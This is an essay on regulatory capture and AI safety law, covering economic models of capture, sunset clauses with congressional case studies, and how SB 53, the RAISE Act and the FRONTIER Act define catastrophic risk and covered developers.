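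Lowering k mostly means regulating the jobs that firms offer to officials. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, show that a firm may prefer to offer a future job instead of a bribe because its hiring of lenient regulators is public, so the next official can expect the same treatment. Banning such jobs would reduce k, but it would also make it harder to recruit people who understand AI models, since developers want to hire them too. De Chiara and Schwarz find that making later employment depend on what the official reported is usually more efficient than a ban. For example, an official who cleared a company's model might have to wait before joining the company, while one who reported a flaw could join immediately.

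### Does it help to have more people who know?

Theory gives some support to dividing a regulator's work among separate bodies. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) finds that splitting tasks and sources of information among several self-interested regulators can reduce each one's freedom to make wasteful deals. *The Public Management of Environmental Risk* (Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet) finds that having one body inspect a risky firm before any accident and another investigate afterwards helps to prevent capture and makes both kinds of inspection more likely. An AI law could similarly have one office test models and another investigate incidents.

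However, the $150 million figure depends on strong assumptions. The three holders must be independent of one another and of the firm, which is doubtful if the developer chooses and pays them all. Each must also hold proof that persuades people without the others' support. A document showing a utility's true costs may do that, but if one evaluator judges that a model is probably too dangerous to release, a developer who has won over the other two can present that evaluator as an outlier.

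Lefebvre and Martimort, in *Delegation, capture and endogenous information structures*, conclude that the scope for capture also depends on whether the firm and the agency share information. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the firm learns whatever the agency learns, so it always knows when there is something to hide. It is harder for a developer to buy silence about a test if it doesn't know the result, or doesn't know that anybody ran the test.

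Outside informants can also mislead legislators, who often wait for complaints from journalists, interest groups and unhappy constituents before they look at what an agency is doing. Lohmann and Hopenhayn (1998) argue in *Delegation and the Regulation of Risk* that when these complaints, or "fire alarms", are crude compared with the problem, the agency's decisions become biased and inconsistent. Adding people who can only report that an AI model seems alarming may make regulation worse, even if it protects against bribery.

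### Powers that leave a trace

Laffont and Tirole's first model gives no reason for narrow mandates. It assumes that the legislature wants only the public good, so permanently limiting what the legislature may do can only make things worse. Their companion paper on regulatory institutions, *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (1989), does give a reason for such limits. In it, the people who write the rules do not trust the people who will apply them and cannot foresee every case.

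For example, US agencies that regulated electricity and telecommunications could set a company's prices but could not pay it money. This rule had puzzled economists because it looks inefficient. Without payments, a company with large fixed costs has to recover them by charging more than it costs to serve one more customer. But an agency that can make payments can hide a favor to the company in the public accounts. If the agency can only set prices, the favor raises customers' bills, which gives them a reason to investigate. If they find proof that the agency protected the company, a court can overrule the decision and punish the agency.

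In Laffont and Tirole's analysis, whether a narrower mandate is better depends on how much waste collusion causes and how good the watchdogs are. For an AI agency, their argument is strongest against powers that officials can use in private, such as the power to excuse one developer from a test. It also exposes a weakness in public oversight of AI. People don't get a monthly bill for the risk of a catastrophe, so they may have little reason to investigate until the harm has happened.

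The most extreme limit is to leave the agency nothing to decide. If a city could do without high-cost electricity, the legislature could refuse to deal with any utility that claimed high costs. A low-cost utility would then gain nothing by pretending its costs were high, so the agency would have no favor to sell. But the city would lose whatever a utility with truly high costs could have supplied. Once enacted, a flat ban on AI models above a certain size would be just as hard to capture, as would having no rule at all.

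### Why might an older agency need less discretion?

No court will enforce a company's promise to reward a regulator for keeping quiet. An official who hides a bad test result this year has to trust the company to return the favor when the official wants a job in five years. Martimort (1999), in *The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies*, therefore treats capture as a result of repeated dealings. Each side keeps its word because it expects to need the other again, so the outcome depends on how patient each side is and what it knows.

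The legislature can safely give a new agency a good deal of discretion because the agency and the industry have not yet learned to collude. As they learn, the best level of discretion falls. In the simplified inequality, k rises with the agency's age. With R at $5 million and k at 0.03, the official stays honest as long as the firm has less than about $167 million at stake. Once k reaches 0.1, the limit falls to $50 million, so a power that was safe in the agency's first year can become unsafe even if the law stays the same.

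This seems to suit AI fairly well, because officials need discretion most at the beginning, when nobody knows which rules to write, and a legislature could replace it with fixed rules as the field matures. But if an AI agency recruits from the developers it regulates, its officials will arrive with the trust that Martimort expects to take years to build. An expiry date would at least force legislators to reconsider the agency's powers, although it would not end officials' ties to developers if the same people stayed in their jobs.

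### What do the models leave out?

In these models, the official knows the truth and hides it in exchange for a reward. But companies can also win officials over through agenda-setting, the channel that Wei's interviewees mentioned most often. An official persuaded this way hides nothing and needs no reward, so limits on gifts would do very little. Lowering S would still reduce what a company is willing to spend on persuasion. Extra evaluators would help only if they had formed their views on AI independently of the companies.

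The models also largely leave out the capture of politicians. Laffont and Tirole call their public-spirited Congress "clearly an oversimplification" and suggest treating the agency and its oversight committee as a single party, supervised by the rest of Congress. That doesn't help if the company influences the majority that writes the limits, and Stigler thought regulation usually began that way. They also leave out the president, arguing that presidents had little actual control over the bureaucracy. This is much harder to accept since Trump v. Slaughter, and a company may be able to influence regulation through the White House without capturing the agency.

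One part of their model deals with coalitions and resembles Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists. Suppose a factory pollutes more as it produces more. A legislature that is unsure of the factory's costs will allow it less output, which pleases nearby residents. Both the residents and the factory can therefore gain when the agency hides those costs from the legislature. The factory's profit rises as the residents become better organized, though this can reverse if the legislature is willing to close the factory. If the residents want cleaner equipment instead of less production, they are better off with an informed legislature and have no reason to pay the agency to hide the costs. By analogy, a group that wants fewer AI models might benefit from legislators' uncertainty about which ones are dangerous, while a group that wants dangerous models fixed would not.

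In practice, capture is also a matter of degree. Moss and Carpenter reviewed the evidence in a volume on capture and found that capture is "neither absolute nor uni-dimensional", whereas in the inequality an official is either honest or bought. A partly captured agency can still do some good, which matters a great deal when the possible harm is very large.

Suppose an agency with the power to block AI models gives in to developers half the time and prevents the harm the other half. A weaker agency can only publish warnings. Nobody captures it, but developers heed only one warning in five. The stronger agency therefore prevents an extra 30 percent of the expected harm. If its delays and the protection it gives to incumbents cost society an extra $3 billion, it is the better choice only if the expected harm exceeds $10 billion. These numbers are invented too, but they illustrate why people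 who accept the whole theory of capture can still disagree about how strong an AI regulator should be.

Hiriart and Martimort (2012), in *How much discretion for risk regulators?*, study how much discretion a legislature should give an agency that knows more than it does about the possible harm but is too friendly to industry. They conclude that the agency should have full discretion if the firm is solvent and only partial discretion otherwise. No AI developer could pay for the damage from a pandemic, so their result favors partial discretion for an AI agency. The agency can still have strong powers, since a legislature can authorize it to block a model and specify in the statute which test results require it to do so.

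## Do expiry dates weaken capture or invite more lobbying?

Martimort's advice to reduce an agency's discretion as it ages is hard to follow, because the agency and the companies it has grown close to both prefer that the legislature do nothing. With an expiry date, the agency loses its power unless the legislature votes to renew it. The draft Great American AI Act has a three-year sunset clause and Utah has put an expiry date in AI law, while the EU's AI Act relies mainly on scheduled reviews.

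The usual objection to expiry dates is that every renewal lets legislators trade their votes for support from lobbyists. Experience with older laws partly supports this objection. It also shows that expiry dates sometimes end rules that nearly everyone wants to keep, a problem that neither side emphasizes.

### What exactly expires?

People use the word "sunset" for several different arrangements.

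| What expires | What happens if nobody acts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A whole law | Its duties, powers and legal protections all end | Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 |
| An agency | The agency closes, and its work stops or moves elsewhere | Texas state agencies |
| A funding authorization | Permission to budget for a program ends, but the law stays | Endangered Species Act |
| A single order | One restriction ends, but the official can usually issue another | Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act |
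| Nothing (a review clause) | The rule continues, and somebody owes a report | US telecommunications rules |

An expired funding authorization often changes little. The Endangered Species Act's authorization expired in 1992, but Congress has kept funding the program. An expiry date on an order limits that one decision, but not the authority used to make it.

A review clause is weaker than any of these. Since 1998, the Federal Communications Commission has had to re-examine its telecommunications rules every two years and decide whether competition has made any of them unnecessary. Such reviews can be useful or nearly useless, depending on who carries them out. *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, Frazier's essay for a Harvard law journal's website, cites a study of more than 1,300 regulations that nine federal agencies reviewed between 2001 and 2006. Those reviews led to very few changes.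 A study of later reviews by 22 agencies, published by 2014, found that agencies revised, clarified or removed text 90 percent of the time.

The effect of an expiry date also depends on who can renew the rule. A 2025 executive order told federal agencies to put expiry dates on many regulations, but an agency can extend a date as often as it likes, by up to five years each time, after taking public comments (Jones Day, *Trump Administration's Regulatory Sunset Executive Order Finds Similarities in Longstanding Texas Act*, 2025). This may help clear out obsolete rules, but it does little about capture, because a captured agency can renew the rules its industry likes and let the others expire.

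### The case for letting inaction end a rule

Alexander Hamilton made an early case for expiry dates in the *Federalist Papers*, where he defended the US Constitution's rule that Congress may not fund an army for more than two years at a time. He argued that legislators would have to debate and vote on the army in public every two years, which would give the opposition a regular chance to raise the alarm. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, reads Hamilton as saying that a coalition acting against the public would find it harder to hold together through several votes than to win once. Gersen finds this plausible but not obviously true, because legislators may pass a temporary law more carelessly than a permanent one.

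Expiry should also make a favor less valuable. Suppose an official can interpret a rule in a way that is worth $10 million a year to an AI developer for as long as the law lasts, and the developer values each year's money at 90 percent of the year before. Gersen's formula for a stream of benefits makes the favor worth

$10 million ÷ (1 − 0.9) = $100 million

under a permanent law. Under a law that certainly ends after three years, it is worth $10 million + $9 million + $8.1 million, or $27.1 million. In the simplified capture model, where each dollar the company spends is worth ten cents to the official and honesty is worth $5 million, the company could offer favors worth $10 million in the first case and only $2.7 million in the second. Expiry turns a profitable deal into an unprofitable one.

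But this works only if the company believes the law might end. If it sees a 70 percent chance of renewal at each deadline, the favor is worth about $55 million, and the company can again offer slightly more than the official gains by being honest. A sunset clause that legislators routinely extend therefore protects against capture much less than its wording suggests.

Gersen puts more weight on information. Legislators responding to a new danger know little, and a second vote lets them use what they have learned since the first. He adds that people often overreact to a danger that has just become vivid, and a temporary law lets the government act without committing itself for good. Repeated votes also give lobbyists a reason to be honest, because legislators can punish anyone who misled them last time. He therefore favors a presumption for temporary laws in areas of high uncertainty, which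 would seem to include frontier AI.

Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, makes a similar case for AI rules with an example from trucking. US regulations require a trucker who stops on the road to set out warning triangles. A driverless truck has nobody to do this, and some unions oppose changing the rule to allow warning lights. If the rule had come with an expiry date, its defenders would have had to explain why it still made sense. Frazier wants each law to state in advance the criteria for judging it, and wants university centers to apply them. He concedes that in practice legislators use the promise of a later review to win over opponents, and the temporary law then becomes permanent.

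Catastrophic risk makes the renewal vote harder than the trucking example suggests. If three years pass without a disaster, legislators can't easily tell whether the law prevented one or none would have happened anyway. Expiry puts the burden of proof on the law's defenders, whose only evidence may be reports and near misses.

Gersen also points out that a company facing costly changes may do as little as possible if it expects the law to lapse. Under a three-year law, for example, a developer might put off building a proper testing team, which would make the law look useless when it came up for renewal. He thinks temporary laws are better at allowing time for outside research than at showing how companies would respond to a permanent rule. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, doubts the argument about overreaction too. She notes that people also ignore dangers that are distant or familiar,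 and that lawmakers spent decades trying to regulate lead, asbestos and cigarettes. If legislators are slow to act on AI risk, an expiry date requires them to act again while they are still inclined to delay.

### What can legislators charge for a renewal?

In 1975, William Landes and Richard Posner argued that interest groups pay more for laws that last. A legislature can't promise that its successors will keep a bargain, but independent courts will go on enforcing the law as written, which makes the bargain more valuable. This implies that groups would pay less for a law that expires, but not that expiry dates reduce total spending on lobbying.

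In the earlier example, a company that would pay $100 million for a permanent rule would pay $27.1 million for a three-year rule, and the same again at every renewal. The present value of all those payments is also $100 million. Gersen argues more generally that interest groups adjust what they will pay to how long they expect a law to last, so there is no reason for all of them to prefer long laws or short ones. Expiry does change who gets paid, since later legislators get a share of what would all have gone to those who passed a permanent law.

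Kysar, developing an argument she first made in 2006, thinks the total does rise. Campaign-finance law limits what a donor can give at one time, so a legislator who votes for a permanent law can't collect its full price at once. If the law expires every few years, donors have a new reason to give at each renewal. Legislators can also threaten to repeal a permanent law, but that is less believable than threatening to let a law expire, because repeal requires both houses and the president to act and expiry requires no action.

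The economist Fred McChesney called this kind of payment rent extraction. *Rent extraction and rent creation in the economic theory of regulation* (McChesney, 1987) argues that groups organize to avoid losses as well as to obtain gains, so a company may pay a politician to leave it alone. Stigler's theory treats industry as the buyer of favors, whereas in McChesney's, politicians create the threat that they are then paid to remove. Both exchanges are self-interested, but a company that pays because it was threatened hasn't captured the politician.

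The best evidence for Kysar's argument comes from tax breaks. Eighteen federal tax provisions were due to expire in 1990, and 69 in 2010. One lobbyist described telling clients that a permanent extension was unlikely, winning them another year, and being rehired as a hero. A member of Congress, asked why these tax breaks were not permanent, answered, "Why, I'd lose all my friends!" By 2010 Congress had been renewing the research tax credit for nearly three decades. When President Obama proposed making it permanent, Senate Republicans asked for an extension instead. Viswanathan (2007), in *Sunset Provisions in the Tax Code*, likewise finds that uncertainty about renewal lets legislators extract money from lobbyists.

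Tax breaks are an imperfect guide to safety rules, though. A company that enjoys a tax break loses it if Congress does nothing, so it has to lobby, whereas a developer that dislikes a safety law can wait for it to expire. The law's supporters have to raise money and find votes every few years, and under Olson's theory a large, scattered public is bad at this. If the law favors incumbents, as R Street fears, they have to defend it against expiry, but if it restrains them, expiry works in their favor. Legislators can solicit support from both camps as the date approaches, which Kysar also expects.

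Gersen argues that temporary laws cost less to influence, so smaller groups that could not afford to compete over a permanent law may be able to take part. This could make the contest fairer but also more wasteful. For AI, a startup association might get a hearing at renewal that it missed when Congress first wrote the law, if it has formed by then and can afford to send someone to Washington.

### Fifty years of state sunset laws

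US states have tried expiry on a large scale. Colorado passed one of the first comprehensive sunset laws in 1976, and about half the states soon passed some version. The citizens' group Common Cause helped lead the movement, which promised to close agencies that couldn't justify their existence. Agencies' terms typically run from four to twelve years, according to the Mercatus Center, and legislative staff or state auditors usually review them.

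Enthusiasm for sunset laws didn't last. Agencies worked hard to prepare for reviews, and legislative committees worked as hard to conduct them, but many people found the benefits hard to see. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi thought states had abolished only trivial regulations, which they would probably have repealed anyway. By the 1990s, several states had repealed their sunset laws or replaced them with performance audits.

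Texas has continued its sunset reviews. An agency first evaluates itself, and the staff of the state's Sunset Advisory Commission then analyze its performance, costs and necessity. According to Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026), the commission next holds public hearings and sends recommendations to the legislature, and the agency closes automatically if lawmakers don't act. The commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews since 1977. Lawmakers abolished 42 agencies and programs outright (about 7 percent of reviews) and another 54 whose work they transferred or consolidated (about 9 percent). The commission also claims $1.1 billion in savings and revenue, and a return of $17 for every dollar spent on it since 1985.

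Those are the commission's own figures, and $1.1 billion over nearly half a century is roughly a dollar per Texan per year. The reforms short of abolition may matter more. Since 2001, the legislature has enacted 80 percent of the commission's recommendations, an unusually high share for an advisory body. A sunset date gives legislators a reason to read a report they might otherwise ignore.

The sunset process also gives lobbyists a bill that has to pass. When legislators must pass a bill to keep the medical board open, for example, anyone with a proposal about medicine has a reason to attach it. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a free-market think tank that likes the idea of sunsets, complains that special interests have used the process to expand the state. It recommends repealing the "must pass" provision and limiting the sunset commission's ability to change what agencies do.

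Two statistical studies are more favorable to sunset laws. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review*, which compares all fifty states, finds that sunset provisions reduce the level of regulation more than any other review procedure it examines. The second, by Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt, compares states that adopted sunset laws with states that did not, using data from 1963 to 2022. Quandt reports in the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* that adoption is associated with a rise of about 27 percent, or $9,000, in output per person within ten years.

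That is almost certainly too large to be the effect of closing a few agencies. Archbridge acknowledges that the average becomes "meaningfully smaller" without the states that lack a good comparison, and that some groups of states show no gain or a loss. Colorado and Texas adopted their laws during the energy boom of the 1970s, which may explain part of the result. The finding that the gains taper off after about five years is easier to believe. Cicero Institute's *New Research* interprets it as a one-time effect in which the first reviews remove the worst agencies and the survivors learn how to pass.

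Neither study measures capture. When the amount of regulation falls, a state may have removed rules that protected established businesses or rules that protected customers. The states' experience does suggest that expiry dates work best where old agencies and rules have accumulated. AI has hardly any of these yet, so a legislature would mainly be using expiry dates to prevent a buildup that they have helped to clear elsewhere.

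### Three lapses in Washington

The Export-Import Bank, a federal agency that helps foreign customers buy American goods, looks like an ideal target for a sunset clause. Its critics called it "Boeing's bank" because so much of its support went to aircraft sales. In 2015, conservative Republicans blocked a House vote on renewing its charter, which lapsed at the end of June. The bank could manage its existing loans but not make new ones.

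The bank's supporters revived its charter within about five months. In October they used a discharge petition, which lets a majority of House members force a vote, and the House approved renewal by 313 to 118. The renewal became law in December as part of a highway bill. The bank still lacked enough board members to approve deals above $10 million until 2019, when Congress also renewed it for seven years. Expiry let the bank's opponents interrupt its work, which they could never have done through repeal, but the companies that benefited from the bank still had majority support in Congress.

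The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, or CFATS, required plants that held dangerous chemicals to assess how terrorists might attack them and to adopt security plans. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the program, with the chemical industry's support. But Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky objected to a quick vote in the Senate, and the program's authority lapsed on July 28. Federal inspectors could no longer enforce the standards, and plants lost a way to check workers against the government's list of suspected terrorists. Two years later, Congress still had not restored the program.

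Paul also played a central role in the third lapse. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) protects companies from lawsuits, including antitrust suits, when they share information about cyber threats with the government or each other. Congress gave it a ten-year term. It expired on September 30, 2025, just before a 43-day government shutdown, and stayed out of force for six weeks.

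Since then, Congress has renewed it in small pieces:

- On November 12, 2025, it extended the law to January 30, 2026, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025) reports.
- The law lapsed again for a few days. A spending bill signed on February 3 then revived it until September 30, according to the same firm's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026).
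- Another stopgap moved the date to December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

Hardly anyone opposes the law itself. The White House wants ten more years, and a House committee voted unanimously in 2025 to extend it through 2035. But Paul chairs the Senate committee responsible for it. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that he will not allow a long renewal without an unrelated amendment, which would forbid the government to pressure social media companies over what their users post. He is seeking a policy he believes in rather than a campaign contribution, but the bargaining works as McChesney and Kysar would predict, because the deadline gives him a renewal to withhold.

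The lapses did less immediate damage than some people expected. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* warned that private exchanges of threat information might collapse without the law. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that share such information, told Roll Call a year after the first expiry that he had not seen "too much change". He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from joining, and that the fight had distracted people from other cybersecurity problems. Companies may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to renew the law. Brown's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* reports that the February renewal was retroactive to September 30, 2025.

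An AI safety law would be harder to repair in this way. Congress can backdate a protection from lawsuits, but it can't criminally punish a company for ignoring a duty that was not in force at the time. A later vote also can't change the fact that a developer released a model without testing it first.

CISA 2015 also gives little support to the idea that renewal brings new information into the law. Daniel wants Congress to update the act for AI, for example to cover "distillation attacks", in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Legislators instead spent their effort on keeping the existing law in force, and the February renewal changed only the expiry date, as Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* explains.

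Many people still lobbied, though. In February 2026 the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told companies that the administration needed "an echo chamber up on the Hill" (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Administration Touts 10-Year Extension of Cybersecurity Law*, 2026). The law firm Wiley Rein recommended that industry pursue "cyber advocacy", including through law firms (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*). By November, 35 industry groups were pressing Congress for an extension (DiMolfetta, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*, 2026). Banks and utilities were among those asking Congress to extend the law through 2035 in the annual defense bill (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026).

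The campaign was public and the law has wide support, so none of this means that industry captured it. But Cairncross's request shows how expiry can encourage capture, because an official who needs companies to lobby to renew a program has a reason to keep them happy. If an AI office depended on a three-year law, its director and the relevant developers would know by the second year whose support the office needed.

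### A watchdog without a law

The Cyber Safety Review Board shows the danger of avoiding Congress altogether, which people worried about these lapses might prefer to do. The Department of Homeland Security created the board in 2022, under an executive order, to investigate major cyber incidents much as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes. The board was not established by statute and could not compel testimony, but in 2024 it published a severe report on Microsoft, whose security failures had let Chinese hackers read the email of senior US officials.

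In January 2025, the department dissolved the board by memo while its members were investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had broken into American telecommunications companies. The memo ended the membership of all the department's advisory committees, and nobody has shown that a company asked for it, so this is weak evidence of capture. Still, any company that disliked the board's scrutiny escaped it without a vote in Congress or a public debate. By contrast, the transportation board, which was established by statute, has been investigating crashes since 1967.

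Weak legal footing can therefore help the people a watchdog investigates at least as much as it restrains the watchdog. A sunset clause is a milder form of the same weakness. In 1978 Congress passed a five-year law creating independent counsels, prosecutors who investigated senior officials. It renewed the law several times, then let it expire in 1999, after independent counsels had investigated presidents of both parties. But a statute with an expiry date stays in force until that date unless Congress repeals it. An AI evaluator that developers might want to be rid of would be much safer with a three-year term set by statute than with an indefinite one that an official could end at any time.

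### How much protection does a lapse cost?

Suppose Congress misses a renewal deadline with probability 0.3, and a missed deadline leaves the law out of force for one year before Congress revives it for a full new term. Each term then brings an average of 0.3 years of lapse. With a term of T years, the share of time out of force is

0.3 ÷ (T + 0.3)

With a three-year term, the law would be out of force for 0.3 ÷ 3.3, or about 9 percent, of the time. With a ten-year term, the share would be 0.3 ÷ 10.3, or about 3 percent. If Congress always revived the law within six weeks, as it did with CISA 2015 in 2025, even a three-year term would leave it out of force only about 1 percent of the time.

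The CFATS lapse suggests a worse possibility, which is that an expired law never comes back. If each renewal carried a 10 percent chance of losing the law for good, a three-year law would face nine renewals before its thirtieth year and have a 39 percent chance of surviving them all, while a ten-year law would face two and have an 81 percent chance. The 10 percent figure is invented, and three famous lapses can't establish the true rate, because Congress renews many other laws on time. But whatever the rate is, a shorter term creates more occasions for a law to be lost.

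An average also assumes that the gaps fall at random, but a developer with a dangerous model could wait a few weeks for a safety law to lapse and then release the model. The calculation leaves out the drawback of a long term, which is that a bad law, or one that mostly protects large companies, could stay in force for ten years. Kysar doubts that legislators can know the right term when they pass a law. A legislature that picks three years for an AI law is assuming that it will know much more by then and will find the time to use what it knows.

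### Can a law keep the deadline and avoid the gap?

One solution is an automatic extension. The federal Bankruptcy Act of 1800 ran for five years "and from thence to the end of the next session of Congress", so bankruptcy cases would still have had a law to govern them if Congress had been late to renew it. Congress repealed the act after three years. A modern version could extend a law once, for a year, if Congress missed the deadline. With a 0.3 chance of missing each deadline, the chance of missing both would be 0.09, and a three-year law would be out of force about 2.7 percent of the time. That is slightly less than for the ten-year law without an extension, and legislators would have more than twice as many occasions to reconsider the law.

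The calculation assumes that the second attempt is independent of the first. Paul's persistence makes this doubtful, since a senator who blocked renewal one year may still be there the next. Archbridge opposes automatic extensions for a different reason. It argues that sunsets work only when the threat of expiry is real, and that an extension reduces the pressure to act. A single short extension seems a reasonable compromise, but one that could repeat indefinitely would turn the sunset clause into a review clause.

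A guaranteed vote deals more directly with obstruction. Senator Edward Kennedy proposed one in 1979 for reviews of federal agencies. The president would send recommendations to Congress, and if the committees did nothing for a year, the recommendations would automatically go to a floor vote in each house. A rule like this might have saved CFATS, and it would let a majority decide on CISA 2015 despite one committee chair's objections. The Export-Import Bank's supporters got a similar vote through a discharge petition, but only months after the bank's charter had lapsed.

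Kysar (2019), in *Dynamic Legislation*, notes that special procedures can remove the threat of a filibuster, by which a minority of senators can block a vote. But Congress enforces its own rules and can set them aside when it wants to, as her earlier article points out. A guaranteed vote would probably survive one stubborn senator, but it would be much less secure against a majority whose leaders would rather not be on record as ending an AI safety law.

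In Tennessee, agencies' rules expire within about a year unless the legislature renews them, and the agencies themselves still face the usual reviews. Cicero calls this the clearest success among states that put expiry dates on rules, with a gain of about $3,000 in output per person, though an effect estimated from one state is uncertain. For AI, the useful feature is that the law lasts while the rules made under it are temporary. An agency could update its testing requirements as models changed, but each requirement would expire within a year unless legislators voted to keep it. The drawback is that legislators would have to vote on technical details every year, and would probably ask the developers to explain them.

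A legislature could also let the parts of a law expire on different dates. The power to block a model gives officials the most to trade and does the most damage if they misuse it, so critics have the best case for a short term there. A duty to report serious incidents gives officials much less to trade, and its value depends on a continuous record. If both expired together, the legislature would have to decide whether to renew the power just as it stopped receiving the reports that might show whether the power was needed.

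## How narrowly can an AI safety law be drawn?

A narrow mandate limits what officials can do with a power before it expires. A legislature can narrow an AI law by listing the harms it addresses, setting a technical test for the models it covers, exempting smaller companies, or withholding powers such as the power to block a release. How much the definition of harm matters depends on which powers the law grants. California's SB 53 doesn't let the state stop a model, so a loose definition would mostly mean more paperwork for developers. The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House in July 2026, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, so its definition of harm would determine which models the Secretary could suspend.

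### Which harms count?

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from a public archive of AI laws, the harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

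- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The words "single incident" exclude harms that are large only in total. If criminals used a model in 10,000 separate frauds that cost $200,000 each, the total would be $2 billion, but no single fraud would come near the threshold. The definition also excludes job losses and biased hiring decisions at any scale, as well as the risk from information that people can already find in much the same form elsewhere. These limits would leave little room for an official to become the "shadow legislator" that Thierer and Chilson feared.

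New York's RAISE Act originally set its threshold at 100 deaths or $1 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The state then amended the act to match California's SB 53, and Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* gives the new threshold as death or serious injury to more than 50 people. A July 2025 draft of SB 53 had also used 100, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis (2025). The choice between 50 and 100 probably matters little, since most accidents would fall below both numbers and an engineered pandemic would exceed them.

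The list of causes matters more. Suppose a gang directs a model throughout an attack that shuts down hospitals and does $2 billion of damage. The attack falls outside SB 53's definition because a human is in charge and the model has not escaped anyone's control. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would cover it, because the bill adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons. The bill also replaces "expert-level" help with help that is not publicly available, which could include much simpler advice. It is narrower than SB 53 in one respect, because it does not count a fall in share prices as property damage.

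The laws also differ on which incidents developers must report. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make the model work) or the loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or is hurt. The FRONTIER Act drops that condition, so officials would also hear about near misses. This broadens the mandate only by giving officials more information.

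### Which models and companies count?

All three measures start from the same technical definition of a frontier model. Its training must have taken more than 10^26 operations (additions and multiplications), it must have learned from a broad data set, and it must be adaptable to many tasks. The measures would therefore not cover a specialized system for designing proteins, even if it could help somebody design a pathogen.

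Larger companies then have additional duties, and here the laws diverge.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic duties | Any developer past 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Heavier duties | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | Same | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion, over 36 months |
| Heaviest duties | No such tier | No such tier | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, over 36 months |

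New York added a revenue test when it amended the RAISE Act. The original act covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single model and more than $100 million in total, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The amended law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same thresholds as California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

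The federal revenue figures cover three years, so a company could meet the $50 million test with less than $17 million a year. The spending test therefore mostly determines which companies are covered. The federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would also account for growth sooner than SB 53, because it would recalculate on the first day of every month. Under SB 53, a company whose sales jump from $100 million to $2 billion this year keeps its lighter duties until January.

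### Should the law cover companies instead of models?

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that AI laws should cover companies based on their characteristics rather than on how they trained a particular model. They accept the use of proxies, which are common in law, but consider training compute a bad proxy for danger. They know of no research showing that models trained with more than 10^26 operations are especially likely to cause a catastrophe. California's SB 1047 used the same threshold, which most of the bill's supporters defended as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4.

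Training compute soon became a rougher measure of what a model can do. In September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons before it answers and does better with more time to reason. That reasoning uses computing power each time someone runs the model, which a threshold based on training compute doesn't count. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a far smaller version that outperformed many frontier models at math and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold.

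Training compute is also hard to define. Lawmakers have to decide whether to count the compute one model uses to write practice problems for another, and whether a training run that crashes and restarts counts twice. A model that keeps learning after release might never finish training. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but neither definition mentions machine-written training data or failed runs. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect states to answer such questions differently, and companies to train just below whichever threshold applies. Regulators would then have to audit training records, at considerable cost and with no matching gain in safety.

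One proposal would regulate companies whose annual spending on AI research or computing exceeds a threshold. American law already regulates banks and insurers as companies, partly because their risky products change so quickly. Such a law could also address dangers that aren't specific to one model, such as an employee sabotaging a safety system or a leak of secret training methods. A critic of regulators might object that the law would cover few companies, perhaps six, but regulate most of what they do.

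There is still a good case for compute thresholds. A developer can estimate the size of a training run before starting it, so it knows early whether the law will apply. SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology, when recommending new definitions, to prefer ones that are simple, that companies can apply in advance, and that outsiders can verify. Compute thresholds are easy to apply in advance, though outsiders can rarely verify the compute used. They also cover laboratories with no customers, and very large training runs cost so much that the thresholds exclude nearly all universities and startups without naming them. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that nobody has found a better technical property to use. Researchers still disagree about how to measure dangerous behavior, which sounds like a more sensible thing to test for, and one purpose of the law is to help them find out.

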